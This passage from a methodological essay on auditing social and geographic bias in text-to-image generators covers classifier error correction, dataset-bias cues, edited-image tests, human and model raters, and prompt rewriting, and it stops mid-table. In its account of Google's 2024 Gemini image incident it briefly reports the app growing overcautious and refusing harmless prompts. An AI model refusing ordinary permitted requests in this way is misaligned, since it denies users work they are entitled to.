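Teo and colleagues used the hand labels to check whether classifiers are as accurate on generated faces as on photographs. ResNet-18 correctly classified 94.7% of female and 98.3% of male faces in photographs, compared with 94.0% and 98.4% in StyleGAN2's images. For the other classifiers and for StyleSwin, the rates also stayed within about two percentage points. This is good evidence for those generators, but both GANs were trained on the same collection of photographs that the researchers used to measure the error rates. They had no such collection for Stable Diffusion, so they used the celebrity photographs instead. This also worked well,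 but they warn that the correction would be unreliable if the photographs were a poor match for the generated images.

Ye's country pictures share the anchors' style but not their content. A prompt that says "economically underdeveloped" probably produces clear cases, while a prompt that names Mexico or Thailand may produce many in-between streets that are harder to classify. If *f* were 0.30 for such a country, a measured 50% would become 29%. If *f* stayed at 0.14 and *t* fell to 0.85, it would become 51%. So the raw figure could be too high or too low. The rates may also differ between countries, for example if the classifier tends to treat palm trees as a sign of poverty.

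The formula also works only if every image belongs to one class or the other. Most faces in the hand-labelled set did, because the researchers chose fairly clear attributes and discarded images the workers could not identify. Race was harder to label. Wei and colleagues showed 300 generated faces to 19 people, who recognised the White, Black and Asian faces 89% to 97% of the time but often confused Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern ones. Wei and colleagues therefore merged these three groups into "Others", which makes the labels more reliable but prevents the audit from detecting changes within the merged group.

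Streets are harder still, because many of them mix rich and poor features. Ye's country prompts also contain neither anchor word, so the corrected share for a country has an exact meaning only if its pictures are a mixture of the two anchor sets. If p(x) and q(x) now stand for the "developed" and "underdeveloped" prompts, and r(x) is the probability that the country prompt produces the picture *x*, the condition is

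r(x) = πp(x) + (1 − π)q(x).

If the mixture assumption holds, any classifier's error rates on the anchors also apply to the pictures of India, and π is the share of "developed" pictures in the mixture. The assumption fails if the pictures of India contain auto-rickshaws and the anchors do not, although a small failure may do little harm.

An auditor can test the mixture condition without labelling anything. Raising the cutoff for "developed" from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the measured share and both error rates, but if the condition holds, the corrected share should stay the same, apart from sampling error. A second classifier with a different design should also give the same corrected share, as the four networks that classified StyleGAN2's faces nearly did. If the corrected shares differ by more than sampling error, the country's pictures are not a mixture of the anchors. Agreement is weaker evidence,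 because classifiers trained on the same anchors may all make the same mistakes on unfamiliar streets. A corrected share below zero is another sign that the condition may not hold. With *f* at 0.14, a country measured at 10% developed would have a corrected share of about −5%. If sampling error could not account for that, the false positive rate for that country must be lower than 14%.

### When a disparity is too large for classifier error

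An auditor who cannot correct a figure may still be able to show that a difference between two groups of images is not the classifier's doing. Suppose the true share π is the same in both groups, and only the error rates differ. The measured shares then differ by

π(t₁ − t₂) + (1 − π)(f₁ − f₂).

This is a weighted average of the two differences in error rates, so it cannot exceed the larger one. If there were no true gap between the groups, a measured gap of 30 points would require either the true positive rate or the false positive rate to differ between them by at least 30 points.

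The emotion study passes this test for its main results. Wei and colleagues generated 56,000 faces with eight open generators, using prompts that named one of six emotions or none, and classified them with FairFace. On photographs, FairFace's accuracy was 97% for gender, 90% for race and 73% for age. The researchers then measured its errors for each emotion on 4,000 generated faces whose prompts stated the gender, race and age. FairFace correctly classified at least 97% of the faces of each gender, and it misclassified at most 2% of Asian faces as White.

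When the prompt asked for a disgusted person, the share of faces classified as White rose from 49.0% to 81.4%, and the Asian share fell from 26.3% to 2.1%. Too few Asian faces were misread as White for such errors to explain the drop. When the prompt asked for an angry person, the share classified as aged 20 to 39 fell from 80.3% to 40.4%, with most of the shift going to ages 40 to 59. FairFace rarely confused young with middle-aged faces.

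FairFace recognised 80% of White faces under disgust and only 70% under happiness. This difference inflates the White count for disgust, though Wei and colleagues mistakenly take it as evidence that the classifier does not inflate the count for negative emotions. But it could add at most ten points to the White share, which rose by 32 points. A more general weakness is that a prompt for "a young Asian female" may produce a more clear-cut face than a prompt that leaves race open, much as Ye's anchors may be clearer than the country pictures. That difference would have to be very large to explain these shifts.

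The study's results on attractiveness are less secure. Disgust increased the share of faces rated low in attractiveness by 9.1 percentage points more for female faces than for male ones. The classifier's overall error rate was 22.7% for female faces and 9.3% for male ones, so the size of the gap does not rule out classifier error. Wei and colleagues argue instead from the direction of the errors. Among female faces of medium attractiveness, the classifier rated 56 of 257 too high and 35 too low. Among male ones, it rated 4 of 304 too high and 27 too low. It therefore tended to overrate women and underrate men, which should have reduced the reported gap. This argument is reasonable if the classifier makes the same kinds of error on grimacing faces as on the faces it was checked on, but a grimace might lower its ratings of women more than its ratings of men. The researchers call the comparison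 indicative.

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, used a less reliable classifier. They gave three generators 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, made 100 images from each, and compared the racial mix with US census figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, assigned the race labels. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 of the images. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.786 between the two researchers and averaged 0.715 between a researcher and Gemini. For the Hispanic label alone, a related measure for several raters was only 0.463.

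The average total variation distance from the census was 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Imagen 4 Fast and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. A classifier that mislabels a fraction *e* of the images can change such a distance by at most *e*, so the gap of 0.002 between the first two generators is far too small to interpret. To produce the gap of 0.14 between either of these and the third, the classifier would have to mislabel about 7% of the images from each generator in the pair, with the errors shifting the two distances in opposite directions. This is possible, because a kappa of 0.715 means disagreement on roughly one image in five if chance agreement is around 30%. It is not very likely, since the same classifier would tend to make similar mistakes on both generators. Mucher and colleagues say that Gemini's errors limit the accuracy of these distances.

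Gemini tended to label as Hispanic some faces that the human raters called White. Stable Diffusion's shortage of Hispanic faces is therefore probably real, and Imagen's excess of White faces is probably larger than measured. Imagen's excess of Hispanic faces in prompts that name places is much more doubtful. Imagen's shortage of Black faces is the safest finding. Gemini classified only 172 of about 15,000 Imagen pictures as Black, although the prompts included places and surnames for which the Black share in the census is above 40%. Classifier error could explain such a low count only if Gemini failed to recognise nearly every Black face.

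By the same reasoning, classifier error alone could explain the gap between Ye's countries above 80% developed and those below 50% only if the error rate differed by at least 30 points between the two groups. The error rates measured on the anchors don't suggest such a difference, but nobody has measured them on the country pictures, where unfamiliar content could have a large effect. Ye could easily adapt the emotion study's check by prompting Wenxin Yige for "economically developed cities in Kenya" and "economically underdeveloped cities in Kenya", doing the same for the other 24 countries, and counting the classifier's apparent mistakes in each. Fifty pictures per prompt would come to 2,500. Someone would have to look at the pictures whose labels didn't match their prompts, because when a "developed" prompt gives a picture labelled "underdeveloped", the classifier may be wrong, or the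 word "Kenya" may have led the generator to produce an underdeveloped city despite the prompt.

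## What the classifier responds to: tests with altered images, real photographs and human raters

An error rate shows how often a classifier's label disagrees with the prompt, but not which part of the picture produced the label. If Wenxin Yige drew blue skies only for "economically developed cities", a classifier could sort the anchors by sky colour without making any errors, so error correction would not reveal that it was relying on the sky.

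The blue skies would be a real pattern in the generator's output, which an auditor could fairly report. But if the classifier used them as a shortcut, the country percentages would partly measure the weather the generator draws for each place. Camera angle, colour or a painterly style could distort the scores in the same way.

### Telling datasets apart

Computer vision researchers have studied such cues by training classifiers to name the dataset an image came from. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, took 1,000 images from each of 12 collections, most of which were meant to show the broad range of the visual world. A simple classifier named the right collection for 39% of new images, compared with 8% by chance. When they cropped the images to show only cars, a classifier for five of the collections still reached 61%, compared with 20% by chance. One collection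 favoured side views and another racing cars.

These habits also affected classifiers trained for an ordinary task, recognizing cars. Torralba and Efros trained each classifier on one collection, and it learned what a car looks like in that collection. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them, was 53.4% on the classifier's own collection and 27.5% on the others.

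Later collections are far larger, but modern networks tell them apart even more easily. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) used three collections of web images (YFCC, CC and DataComp), with a million training images from each. Their main network was right 84.7% of the time, against 33% by chance, and a ResNet-50, the design Ye used, reached 83.8%. A tiny network with 7,000 adjustable weights reached 72.4%. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

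Liu and He also ran a control in which they split a single collection at random into three parts and trained a network to tell the parts apart. The network could memorise small training sets perfectly, but it scored about 33% on new images. An auditor could run the same check by splitting the "developed" anchors into two random halves. If a classifier could tell the halves apart on new images, that would point to a fault in the procedure, such as near-identical pictures in both the training and test sets.

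### Which cues are enough

To find out what the network relied on, Liu and He degraded all the images and retrained it. Accuracy was 78.1% with heavy blur, 75.1% with strong noise and 68.4% when they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that faint technical traces, such as those left by file compression, could not be the main explanation for the network's accuracy.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, went further and kept only one kind of information at a time. They used the same three collections and trained a new network for each version of the images:

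| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 82.0% |
| Its average colour | 48.5% |
| All its pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Boxes naming the detected objects | 61.9% |
| A one-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |

Accuracy stayed close to 82% when each image was cut into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and the squares were shuffled, so the network could classify the images with little information about the layout of the scene.

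The cues overlap. For example, an image whose caption mentions a beach is also likely to contain a lot of blue. The table shows which cues are enough to identify the collection an image came from, but the network trained on whole images may have used any combination of them.

The obvious first test for Ye's anchors would be to train a classifier on only the average colour of each picture, which takes minutes. If it identified the "developed" anchors 85% of the time, the 93% from the full pictures would be weak evidence that the ResNet-50 had picked up anything about roads or buildings. If the colour classifier scored 55%, average colour alone could not explain the ResNet-50's result.

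### Traces of resizing

Tests with damaged images can rule out only the cues that the damage removes. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, noticed that the original image sizes differ across the three collections. Researchers resize every image to one standard size before training, which leaves slight traces that depend on the original size.

Their clearest test used 1,000 computer-generated textures with no objects in them. Three networks trained to identify which collection an image came from assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp when the originals measured 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in that collection. When the originals measured 640 by 640 pixels, the networks assigned 49% to 57% to CC, more than to any other collection. The textures had no content that could favour either collection, so the change must come from the size of the originals.

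Saleknia and Sabokrou's other evidence is weaker. They subtracted a resized copy of each image from the original and trained networks on the difference, reaching 88% to 89% accuracy. But the difference contains the fine edges of real objects as well as traces of resizing. They also shrank all images to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged them again. Accuracy fell from around 85% to around 70%, but shrinking the images also removes real detail.

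They then grouped the images by content, using DINOv2 features without dataset labels. The groups matched the collections for 47% of images, and they concluded that differences in content are small. However, grouping finds the largest divisions among the images, which may not be the ones that separate the collections. A simple classifier trained on the same features reached 66.9% accuracy, and classification using only the captions from Zeng and colleagues was almost as accurate. The collections therefore differ in content, but by less than an accuracy of 85% suggests.

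Resizing is probably not a problem for Ye's anchors, since one service made all of them, presumably at the same size. It would be a serious problem for an auditor comparing generated pictures at 1,024 pixels with photographs at 400.

### Signatures of generators

Image generators leave distinctive traces in their pictures that a classifier can detect. In *Guess the Unified Model*, Cekinmez, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to five open models that handle both text and images, and trained a classifier to identify which model made each picture. With 25,000 training images per model, it was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It was still right 98.7% of the time on blurred images, 85.2% on images of 32 by 32 pixels and 72.7% on images with their pixels shuffled.

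These signatures may come partly from the training data. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate generator on each of the three web collections. A classifier then identified the correct generator for 77.6% of the generated images, nearly matching its accuracy at identifying which collection a real image came from.

A signature shared by both sets of anchors is harmless, but a service could replace its model partway through a study. If Ye had made the "traditional" anchors before such a change and the "modern" ones after it, the classifier could have sorted them by signature. Five hundred pictures per set might be enough for that, because the classifier in *Guess the Unified Model* reached 59.8% accuracy with 500 per model, three times the chance rate. Sending the prompts in random order would prevent the problem without requiring more pictures.

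Cekinmez and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could tell from an image which of five languages the prompt was in. For four of seven models, including those from Google and OpenAI, it could not. For two others it was right more than half the time. One of these, Show-o2, often drew Asian women when the prompt was in Japanese or Chinese, whatever the subject. An audit that uses Chinese prompts, as Ye's did, could find patterns in such a model that English prompts would not produce.

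### Changing one feature of a street

The most direct test of a city classifier is to change one thing in a picture and see whether the score changes. An auditor could take 100 of the country pictures and use an image editor (a generator that alters an existing picture on request) to turn sunshine into cloud without changing the street.

*Exposing Blindspots* provides a useful template for tests with altered images. It started with a green mannequin on a white background and used image editors to add a background, text in the local script, food, clothing and accessories, one after another. People from the country concerned rated each step. Image quality declined as the edits accumulated, and the text was often gibberish. An auditor should therefore apply each edit to the original picture, so that damage doesn't build up.

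A single edit can change more than the auditor asked for. When the researchers asked for a picture "in the style" of another country, the editors often turned non-American scenes into drawings or paintings but kept American ones photographic. If a classifier had learned to associate pictures that look painted with "traditional", such an edit would raise its score for "traditional" even if the buildings stayed the same.

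A control edit helps to measure this side effect. The auditor asks the editor to reproduce each picture unchanged and subtracts the resulting change in the logit:

effect = average of (logit after the edit − logit after the control edit).

Invented results for "developed" might look like this:

| Edit | Average change in logit | After subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the picture | −0.3 | 0 |
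| Sunshine to cloud | −2.6 | −2.3 |
| Smooth road to broken road | −1.1 | −0.8 |

If adding clouds to an image lowered the classifier's confidence score from 0.90 to 0.47, but breaking up the road lowered it only to 0.80, the classifier would be responding more to weather than to the state of the road. This could happen even if its accuracy on the anchors were 93%.

Building height is harder to judge than weather. Lowering every tower to three storeys would probably reduce the "modern" score a lot, and whether that counts as a fault depends on what the auditor means by modern. Before running the test, the auditor has to decide which edits should change the score, because otherwise they could explain almost any result afterwards as part of the concept.

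### Covering part of the picture

An auditor who doesn't trust the image editor can hide parts of the picture instead. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) does this with a collection of face photographs. A network given only the 20-by-20-pixel square in the top left corner of each photograph classified the photographs far better than chance, although the square did not include the face.

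For a city classifier, the equivalent is to train a new network on only the strip of sky at the top of each anchor. High accuracy would mean that the sky is enough to identify the prompt. The auditor could test whether the original classifier relies on the sky by covering it with a grey band in new pictures and running that classifier on them. The band may change the label simply because it is unfamiliar, so the auditor should also cover an equally large area elsewhere and compare the effects.

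Heatmaps, which highlight the regions that most affect a network's output, are quicker but less informative. Heatmaps made by Zeng and colleagues highlighted a herd of elephants in one image and a table and chair in another. On a street view, a bright patch over a building would not show whether the network had responded to the building's height, colour or peeling paint.

### New wordings and other generators

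If a classifier trained on "economically developed cities" has learned something about wealth, it should also recognise pictures generated for "wealthy neighbourhoods". Ye could have tested this with a few hundred more pictures.

Cekinmez and colleagues trained each classifier on pictures of one subject to identify which of seven generators had made them, then tested it on nine other subjects. Chance was 14%. The classifier trained on buildings scored 71.1% on buildings and between 30.2% and 53.0% on the other subjects, which suggests that some of what it had learned applied to the other subjects and some only to buildings. Scores also depended on which subject was used for training and which for testing. A classifier trained on vehicles scored 24.4% on food, while one trained on food scored 39.1% on vehicles.

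A city classifier's accuracy might fall from 93% to 70% when the wording of the prompts changes. The classifier may have learned a cue specific to the first wording, or the generator may draw the two phrases differently. Some pairs of prompts are also harder to separate than others, so a classifier trained and tested on the second wording would provide a baseline. If accuracy stayed high after the change, the auditor could rule out cues tied to one phrase, but the classifier might still rely on blue skies that the generator draws for every word suggesting money.

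If the classifier is less accurate on another generator's pictures, that generator may have different associations with "modern", or its colours and textures may differ from those the classifier was trained on. Repeating the test on outlines or depth maps, which record only shapes and distances, would remove much of the difference in texture. Good results across several generators would show that the classifier does not depend on one generator's style. They would be weaker evidence against shortcuts, because generators trained on similar web images may share them.

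### Training on generated images and testing on photographs

Real photographs are a more demanding test. For their classification accuracy score, Ravuri and Vinyals replaced all the training images in ImageNet with generated ones of the same classes, trained a ResNet-50 on these and measured its accuracy on photographs. The results at 256 by 256 pixels were:

| Source of the training images | Correct label ranked first | Correct label in the top five | Fréchet distance from real images |
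|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 73.1% | 91.5% | 2.5 |
| BigGAN-deep | 42.7% | 65.9% | 11.8 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.8% | 77.6% | 38.1 |

BigGAN-deep was then among the best generators by the usual measures, and its images were closer to real ones by the Fréchet distance, but they were worse as training data. The score also showed classes for which each generator produced poor images, which an overall distance does not show.

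A generator can score well without matching reality. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator could produce realistic images half the time and pure noise the other half. The noise wouldn't resemble any photograph, so a classifier could ignore it and still label photographs correctly. A generator that had memorised its training photographs would score as well as the photographs themselves.

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 on 200 ImageNet classes, with 500 generated images per class. When the prompt was only the class name, classifiers trained on newer models' images tended to be less accurate on photographs. The models that followed prompts best on standard benchmarks tended to produce the worst training data.

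The main reason appears to be lack of variety. With short prompts, the newer models produced pictures that clustered around a few typical examples, and many real photographs had no similar generated picture. Classifiers trained on photographs had comparatively little trouble labelling the individual pictures, but the set as a whole was too narrow. Detailed captions helped a great deal, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues wrote them from real photographs, which brings in variety from outside the generator. Even with these captions, texture improved very little.

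"Economically developed cities" is much closer to a class name than to a detailed caption. If the finding holds for streets as well as objects, repeating Ye's study with a newer generator could produce a classifier that is more accurate on the anchors but worse at judging real cities.

### What a failure on photographs can mean

Suppose a classifier trained on Wenxin Yige's anchors labels photographs of new low-rise suburbs as "traditional". It has failed as a measure of real cities, but it may still be an accurate measure of what Wenxin Yige draws for "modern cities" if the generator draws only towers.

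The failure could also come from texture. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found a smaller gap between generated and real training data when they used depth maps, which contain no texture. The classifier might therefore mislabel a photograph even if its content were familiar. To test this, an auditor could use Wenxin Yige itself to generate images of "a modern low-rise suburb". If the classifier also labelled those images traditional, unfamiliar photographic texture could not be the reason, and building height would be the most likely explanation.

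Good results on real photographs can also mislead, because photographers may prefer to show poor districts in dust and rich ones at dusk with the lights on. A generator trained on their pictures would reproduce this habit, and a classifier that had learned it would do well on both real and generated images. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) describes such preferences for lighting and point of view as "capture bias". Plain images taken at fixed intervals along a road, at the same time of day, would be a better test than pictures from a photo-sharing site.

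### CLIPScore and human ratings

People can judge whether a street looks poor without knowing which prompt produced the image, so their ratings provide a check that is independent of the prompt. These ratings often differ from automatic scores. *Exposing Blindspots* tested image-editing models by having them alter pictures five times in a row, each time with an instruction to make the picture represent a given subject in a given country. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a picture matches a text, stayed flat or rose slightly over the five edits. Ratings by people from the country fell sharply for most combinations of country and editing model.

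The human score averages two ratings, one for image quality and one for cultural representation. Some of the fall in this score may therefore reflect blurred or damaged pictures, which CLIPScore was not designed to detect. The result still shows that people can rate a picture lower even when it matches the text as well as before.

The study also tested its own measure, in which a vision-language model answers questions based on Wikipedia articles. Out of four versions of a picture, the measure chose the same best version as people 73.8% of the time and the same worst version 83.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But people generally preferred the unedited picture, so a rule that always chose the original as best and the fifth edit as worst might do nearly as well. Until the measure is compared with that rule, its agreement with people is not evidence of cultural judgment.

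In an earlier, larger study, *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 people in 27 countries how well generated pictures of things such as houses, roads and cities matched their own surroundings. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 2.39 when the prompt named no country and 3.49 when it named the rater's country.

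CLIP could detect that difference. In at least 96% of the cases where people gave higher ratings to pictures made with the country's name, CLIP did too. But when Basu and colleagues compared individual pairs of pictures, CLIP agreed with people about which was more representative only 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. For pictures whose prompts named a country, its scores had almost no correlation with people's ratings across countries (0.01). CLIP could recognise the effect of a word in the prompt without measuring how much a picture looked like the place, and Ye's test accuracy is evidence only of the first ability.

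Human raters also use shortcuts. Basu and colleagues found correlations of 0.21 to 0.62 between how representative and how realistic people found the pictures, and the raters said that realism had influenced them. The researchers also received only three responses from Kenya and two from Nigeria, and South Africa was the only African country in the final sample. Ratings are scarce for some of the countries where an auditor would most want to check a low development score.

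### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models are a cheap substitute for human raters, but they can respond to things unrelated to the picture. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) gave such models 300 prompts about everyday life and customs in ten countries. For each prompt, the model chose the best of three or four generated pictures, and Seo looked up how people had rated that picture on a scale from 0 to 1.

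A model with 4 billion parameters chose the first picture in 49% of calls, compared with 28% expected by chance. Reordering the pictures changed its choice for 60% of the prompts. It still preferred the first position when the pictures were labelled with arbitrary codes instead of letters. Its choices had an average human rating of 0.770, compared with 0.730 for a random pick and 0.799 for the picture with the highest CLIP similarity.

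A model from the same family with 8 billion parameters showed almost no preference for the first picture, choosing it in 27% of calls. Its choices averaged about 0.83, better than CLIP's. Changing the order of the pictures still changed its choice for 43% of prompts.

CLIP did much better here than in the study by Basu and colleagues, probably because the tasks differed. Seo's ratings recorded whether a picture satisfied its prompt, which is close to what CLIP measures, whereas Basu's raters compared pictures with the real streets and houses around them.

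Agreement between two automatic judges can be misleading. The 4-billion-parameter model and a smaller one from another developer both tended to choose pictures shown early. On the 59 prompts where they agreed, the pictures they chose had lower ratings than random picks would have.

*GeoDiv*'s model rated pictures on a scale rather than choosing between several, so this bias may not affect its results. An auditor using that method could still ask each question once with the scale running from poor to rich and once from rich to poor, and discard a judge model whose ratings depended on the direction.

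### Checking a city classifier against people

A check of Ye's classifiers would not need to be large. Twenty pictures for each of the 25 countries, with five raters per picture, would give 2,500 ratings. The raters would judge how developed each street looked without knowing the country in the prompt, and would rate the weather and the picture's realism separately.

Convergent validity requires the classifier's logits to rise with the development ratings. The auditor should calculate the correlation between the two within each country as well as across all countries. If pictures of one country got high scores and ratings and pictures of another got low scores and ratings, the overall correlation would be strong even if the classifier could not tell a poor street from a rich one in either country. CLIP's results in the 27-country study show that an automatic score can get a broad comparison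 right but still fail at a finer one.

Even a good classifier would not reach a correlation of 1, because both measurements contain noise. A standard formula gives the expected value:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the ratings).

Reliability here is the correlation between two repetitions of the same measurement. If it were 0.8 for the classifier when retrained on new anchors and 0.6 for the raters, the observed correlation between classifier and raters could be at most about 0.69. A result of 0.6 would then be strong evidence that the classifier measured what the raters judged, while 0.2 would suggest that it mostly measured something else.

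To test discriminant validity, the auditor would compare pictures with the same development rating and check whether cloudy or less realistic ones got lower scores. The edited pictures would test this more directly, since only the weather would differ.

Ye's ranking of countries cannot replace this check. The ranking roughly follows national income, but Ye was testing whether Wenxin Yige draws richer countries as more developed, so this result cannot also be used to show that the classifier measures development. A classifier that responded to blue skies would give a similar ranking if the generator drew bluer skies for richer countries.

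The choice of raters also matters, because people in Beijing and Nairobi might disagree about how developed a street of low concrete shops looks. If they did, the auditor would have to report results separately for each group and specify whose judgment the label "developed" reflects.

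## Cases in which other parts of the system shaped the image

A classifier that agreed perfectly with human raters would still measure only the pictures that a service delivers. A commercial service does more than pass the user's words to an image model, and any of these steps can change the result:

| Step | What it does | Possible effect on pictures of cities in Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A language model expands or alters the prompt | Adds "bustling market" or "gleaming skyline" |
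| Translation | Converts the prompt into another language | Replaces a word with one that has different associations |
| Safety filters | Block prompts or finished pictures | Remove scenes with signs of conflict |
| Preference tuning | Trains the image model further on pictures that people liked | Makes streets tidier or more picturesque |
| Guidance strength | Sets how strongly sampling is pushed towards the prompt | Makes typical features more frequent |
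| Selection | Generates several candidates and delivers the one with the best score | Favours the most obviously "Kenyan" picture |

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes several of these steps in one product. ChatGPT wrote the prompts that reached the image model, and classifiers and blocklists screened the text. Other classifiers screened the pictures. If they flagged a picture as sexually suggestive, the system generated it again while steering away from whatever had triggered the classifier. In early tests, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI then tuned ChatGPT to rewrite prompts so that they specified more diverse people, which could change how many faces an auditor counts in each group even if the image model's weights stayed the same.

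Auditors have limited control over prompt rewriting. According to Microsoft's documentation for its version of DALL·E 3, *Prompt transformation*, customers could read the rewritten prompt but could not turn rewriting off. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, customers can turn rewriting off for Imagen models, but it is on by default for several versions, and the service returns the rewritten prompt only if the original has fewer than 30 words. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) describes an experiment with 2,059 people in which researchers tried to suppress DALL·E 3's rewriting for one group by adding a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged.

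### Traditional clothes in pictures of 206 nationalities

Products from OpenAI and Google often show people in traditional clothes that the user did not ask for. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) prompted DALL·E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for pictures of people from 206 countries cooking, jogging, playing soccer, drinking coffee and working on a laptop. This produced 2,060 pictures, one for each combination of country, activity and product.

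Alsudais labelled the pictures by hand and found traditional attire in 28.4% of them (31.1% for DALL·E 3 and 25.7% for Gemini). The rate was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. Of the jogging and soccer pictures, 15.9% showed clothes unsuited to the sport. With one picture per combination, the data support comparisons between regions much better than claims about single countries. Alsudais also had to leave out South Sudan, Sudan and Myanmar because safety filters on OpenAI's service flagged or blocked prompts for those countries.

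OpenAI's service returned its rewritten prompts, so Alsudais could check whether they explained the traditional attire in the pictures. The rewritten prompt for a Saudi couple cooking at home specified "traditional Saudi Arabian attire". Across all five activities, the word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts for pictures with traditional attire, compared with 16.6% for pictures without it.

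Part of that gap comes from pooling the activities. The word appeared in 88% of rewritten prompts for cooking, 32% for coffee and at most 10% for each of the other three. Cooking and coffee also had the most traditional attire, so the pooled figures would differ even if the word and the clothes were unrelated within each activity. If DALL·E 3's traditional pictures were spread across the activities like those of the two products combined, the mix of activities alone would put the word in about 39% of prompts for traditional pictures and 22% for the others, a difference about half the size of the observed gap.

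The count of the word "traditional" is also a rough measure of how often the rewritten prompts specified traditional clothes. The word can describe a dish or a kitchen, and a prompt can describe such clothes in other words, as one did with sports clothes "reflecting their cultural context". The rest of the gap could exist because rewriting led the image model to draw traditional clothes, or because the rewriter and the image model had separately learned to associate the same countries with them. To find out, an auditor would have to give the image model the same detailed prompt with and without the words about clothing.

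According to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, the Gemini 3 series, which includes the image model, reasons through prompts by default. That reasoning could add details much as a rewriter does, so Gemini's similar rate doesn't show that traditional attire appears without rewriting.

### Automatic scores and the country's name

Alsudais also tested three ways of scoring how well a picture matches a text: CLIP, an open version of a similar model called ALIGN, and GPT-4.1 mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The table gives the average score for pictures with traditional attire minus the average for the other pictures, in standard deviations. A positive number means that pictures with traditional attire scored higher.

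| Text compared with the picture | CLIP | ALIGN | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Shorter description with the country's name | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| The same description without the country's name | 0.22 | −0.34 | −0.14 |

Removing the country's name from the shorter description lowered all three numbers. ALIGN then gave clearly higher scores to pictures without traditional attire. GPT-4.1 mini's result also reversed, but by a negligible amount, and CLIP still scored traditional pictures higher. The name therefore explains much of the advantage of traditional pictures for ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini, but only part of it for CLIP. These averages also compare pictures from different countries, so differences other than clothes, such as the setting, could explain some of the gaps in scores.

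Scores like these matter if a service uses them to select pictures. Suppose ALIGN's advantage of 0.61 also holds between two pictures of the same country, and that the scores follow bell curves of equal width. If a service made one traditional and one non-traditional picture each time and delivered the one with the higher score, about two thirds of the delivered pictures would be traditional, even though the image model had drawn both kinds equally often.

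### Gemini's pictures of the past

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, a case that De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić cite as a failure of historical accuracy. Google stopped the app from generating people, and Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the decision in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature, which used the image model Imagen 2, to show a range of people, because users all over the world might ask for football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The app also became too cautious over time and refused harmless prompts.

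If that account is right, the pictures are poor evidence of what Imagen 2 represented about history. If something else in the system called for soldiers of different races, an image model could produce these pictures whether or not it had accurate information about the German army. Raghavan does not specify whether the tuning changed the prompts, the model's weights or both. A change to the weights would have given the model itself a tendency to draw varied groups, but the model could still have had accurate information about who served in the army.

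Experimental evidence supports Google's explanation, although Google had an obvious interest in blaming the tuning. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 because Google had switched off the feature in Gemini. They collected 756 examples of groups involved in historical events and compared plain prompts with prompts that also called for diversity. One measure was the share of seven racial groups that a picture correctly included or left out, according to FairFace. For DALL·E 3, this share fell from 64.9% with plain prompts to about 56.5% with either of two diversity instructions.

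But DALL·E 3 got about 35% of these judgments wrong even with plain prompts, and the instructions added only eight points. Some of that 35% may be FairFace's errors, and OpenAI's prompt rewriter may have added diversity to the plain prompts. Stable Diffusion, which has no such rewriter, got a similar share wrong (36.3%). Some of Gemini's false pictures might therefore have appeared without the tuning.

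Other parts of a system can also make an image model look better informed than it is. Wan and colleagues had a language model add historical facts from Wikipedia to the prompts that called for diversity. With these additions, DALL·E 3 scored about 69%, higher than with plain prompts. Someone who saw only the images could have thought the facts came from the image model rather than from Wikipedia.

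### Guidance strength

At each step of sampling, a diffusion model can predict the noise in the picture twice, once using the prompt and once ignoring it. The system combines the two predictions:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt).

The number *w* is the guidance strength. At 1, the system simply uses the prediction with the prompt, and higher values exaggerate the difference that the prompt makes. In the ideal case, as Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the probability of a picture *x* becomes proportional to

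p(x) × p(prompt | x)^w.

Suppose that, without a prompt, a generator draws towers half the time and low streets half the time. A country's name fits low streets 1.5 times as well as towers. The prompt "modern cities" fits towers three times as well as low streets, and "traditional cities" does the reverse. The formula then gives:

| Guidance strength | Share of low streets for the country | Best possible accuracy on the two anchor sets |
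|---|---|---|
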